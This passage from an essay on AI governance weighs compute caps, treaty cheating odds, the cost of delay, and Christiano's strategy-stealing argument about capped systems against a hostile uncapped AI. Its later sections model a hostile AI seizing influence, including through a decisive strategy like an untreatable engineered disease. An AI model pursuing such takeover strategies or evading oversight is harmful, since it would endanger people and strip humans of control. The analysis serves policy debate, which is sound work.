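If the gain is 2.5-fold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 10^25 after five years, the level at which Aguirre now asks only for registration. If AI researchers raised the gain to tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall that far in two years.

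Aguirre estimates that cheaper chips also cut the cost of the same amount of computing by about 30% a year. If both trends continue, a forbidden training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.7 million in five years, and inspectors would have to watch universities and small firms as well as a few giant data centres.

Aguirre concedes most of this. The agency could lower the limit, but he accepts that computing power might eventually become irrelevant and that governments would then have to regulate ability or risk directly. He defends the plan because it would gain time. That may be enough to meet the lead condition. A treaty that held for five years would give capped systems 60 months instead of nine, enough for 26 months of proofs and a slow round of adoption.

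### The case against a shared cap

The most common objection to a cap is that somebody will cheat. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance each year of finding a secret project. A project that needs three years goes undetected 12.5% of the time, but one that needs six months goes undetected 71% of the time. Cheating is therefore hard at first and gets easier as better algorithms shorten the time a project needs.

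Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He instead wants laws that slow the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

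Lifland doubts that one country can slow down for long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal is probably necessary. He would pause research on better AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

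Aguirre's deeper reply is that cheating would not benefit the government that cheats. If nobody can control superintelligence, a government that builds it in secret loses power along with everyone else. That would make a treaty much easier to keep than most arms agreements, but only if governments believe it, because a leader who expects to control superintelligence has a strong reason to cheat.

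A cap also delays benefits, and some people will die before they arrive. Keep The Future Human replies that waiting and rushing are not symmetrical, because if people wait until advanced AI is safe, almost everyone will still get to enjoy it. About 60 million people die each year. If uncapped AI could prevent a third of those deaths and a cap delayed it by five years, the delay would result in 100 million more deaths, equal to 1.25% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the cap would still save more lives than the delay lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. People who think advanced AI is very dangerous will readily accept that tradeoff. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a halt, and on that view a cap might reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

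The last objection is that permits concentrate power, because whoever issues them decides who may use large amounts of computing. Aguirre admits that within a country this looks a lot like nationalizing computation, but prefers it to a government taking over the most powerful AI itself. Several authorities could also share control of each permit, so that no single one could switch off a rival. But a shared cap protects people from concentrated power only if it also binds the governments that enforce it. If governments exempted their own armies, the state would have uncapped AI and nobody else would.

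### When capped systems hold most of the resources

Even without a treaty, the capped side might stay ahead by being much bigger. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best argument for this. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy as if playing second, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

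Christiano assumes that something similar holds for influence over the future. People, helped by AI on their side, could use their resources to gain influence in any way a hostile AI could use its own. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they can copy whatever the hostile AI does with its 1%, at 99 times the scale, and should end up with about 99% of the influence.

Capped systems can copy only some of what a more capable rival does. They can imitate a rival that builds factories, buys chips or hires lobbyists, and they can use many inventions once they have seen them. But they can't copy a plan that depends on continually solving problems beyond human reach. Christiano's argument assumes that the AI on people's side is about as capable as its opponents, which no longer holds if that AI is capped and its opponents aren't.

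If the uncapped rival's only advantage is faster growth, a capped side with a large majority still has time before the rival catches up. The table shows how much time, using the same growth rates as the earlier comparison of capped and uncapped economies.

| Capped side's starting share | Uncapped grows 40% a year, capped 30% | Uncapped grows 100% a year, capped 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 62 years | 11 years |
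| 90% | 30 years | 5 years |
| 60% | 5 years | 11 months |

However, a rival with a decisive method wouldn't have to catch up. If it could design a disease that no capped biologist could treat, a 1% share might be enough. Copying that strategy wouldn't help the majority, because releasing a second disease wouldn't protect anyone.

Human supervision can also limit what a capped system achieves. Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI which defers to its user also inherits the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand subtle strategies. A capped system that waits for approval may therefore not carry out a plan it is capable of, because its user doesn't understand the plan.

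No single developer is close to holding 90% of the chips, so the capped side would have to be an alliance of companies or states. An alliance with that share would have a better option than copying its rivals, because it could refuse to sell them more chips.
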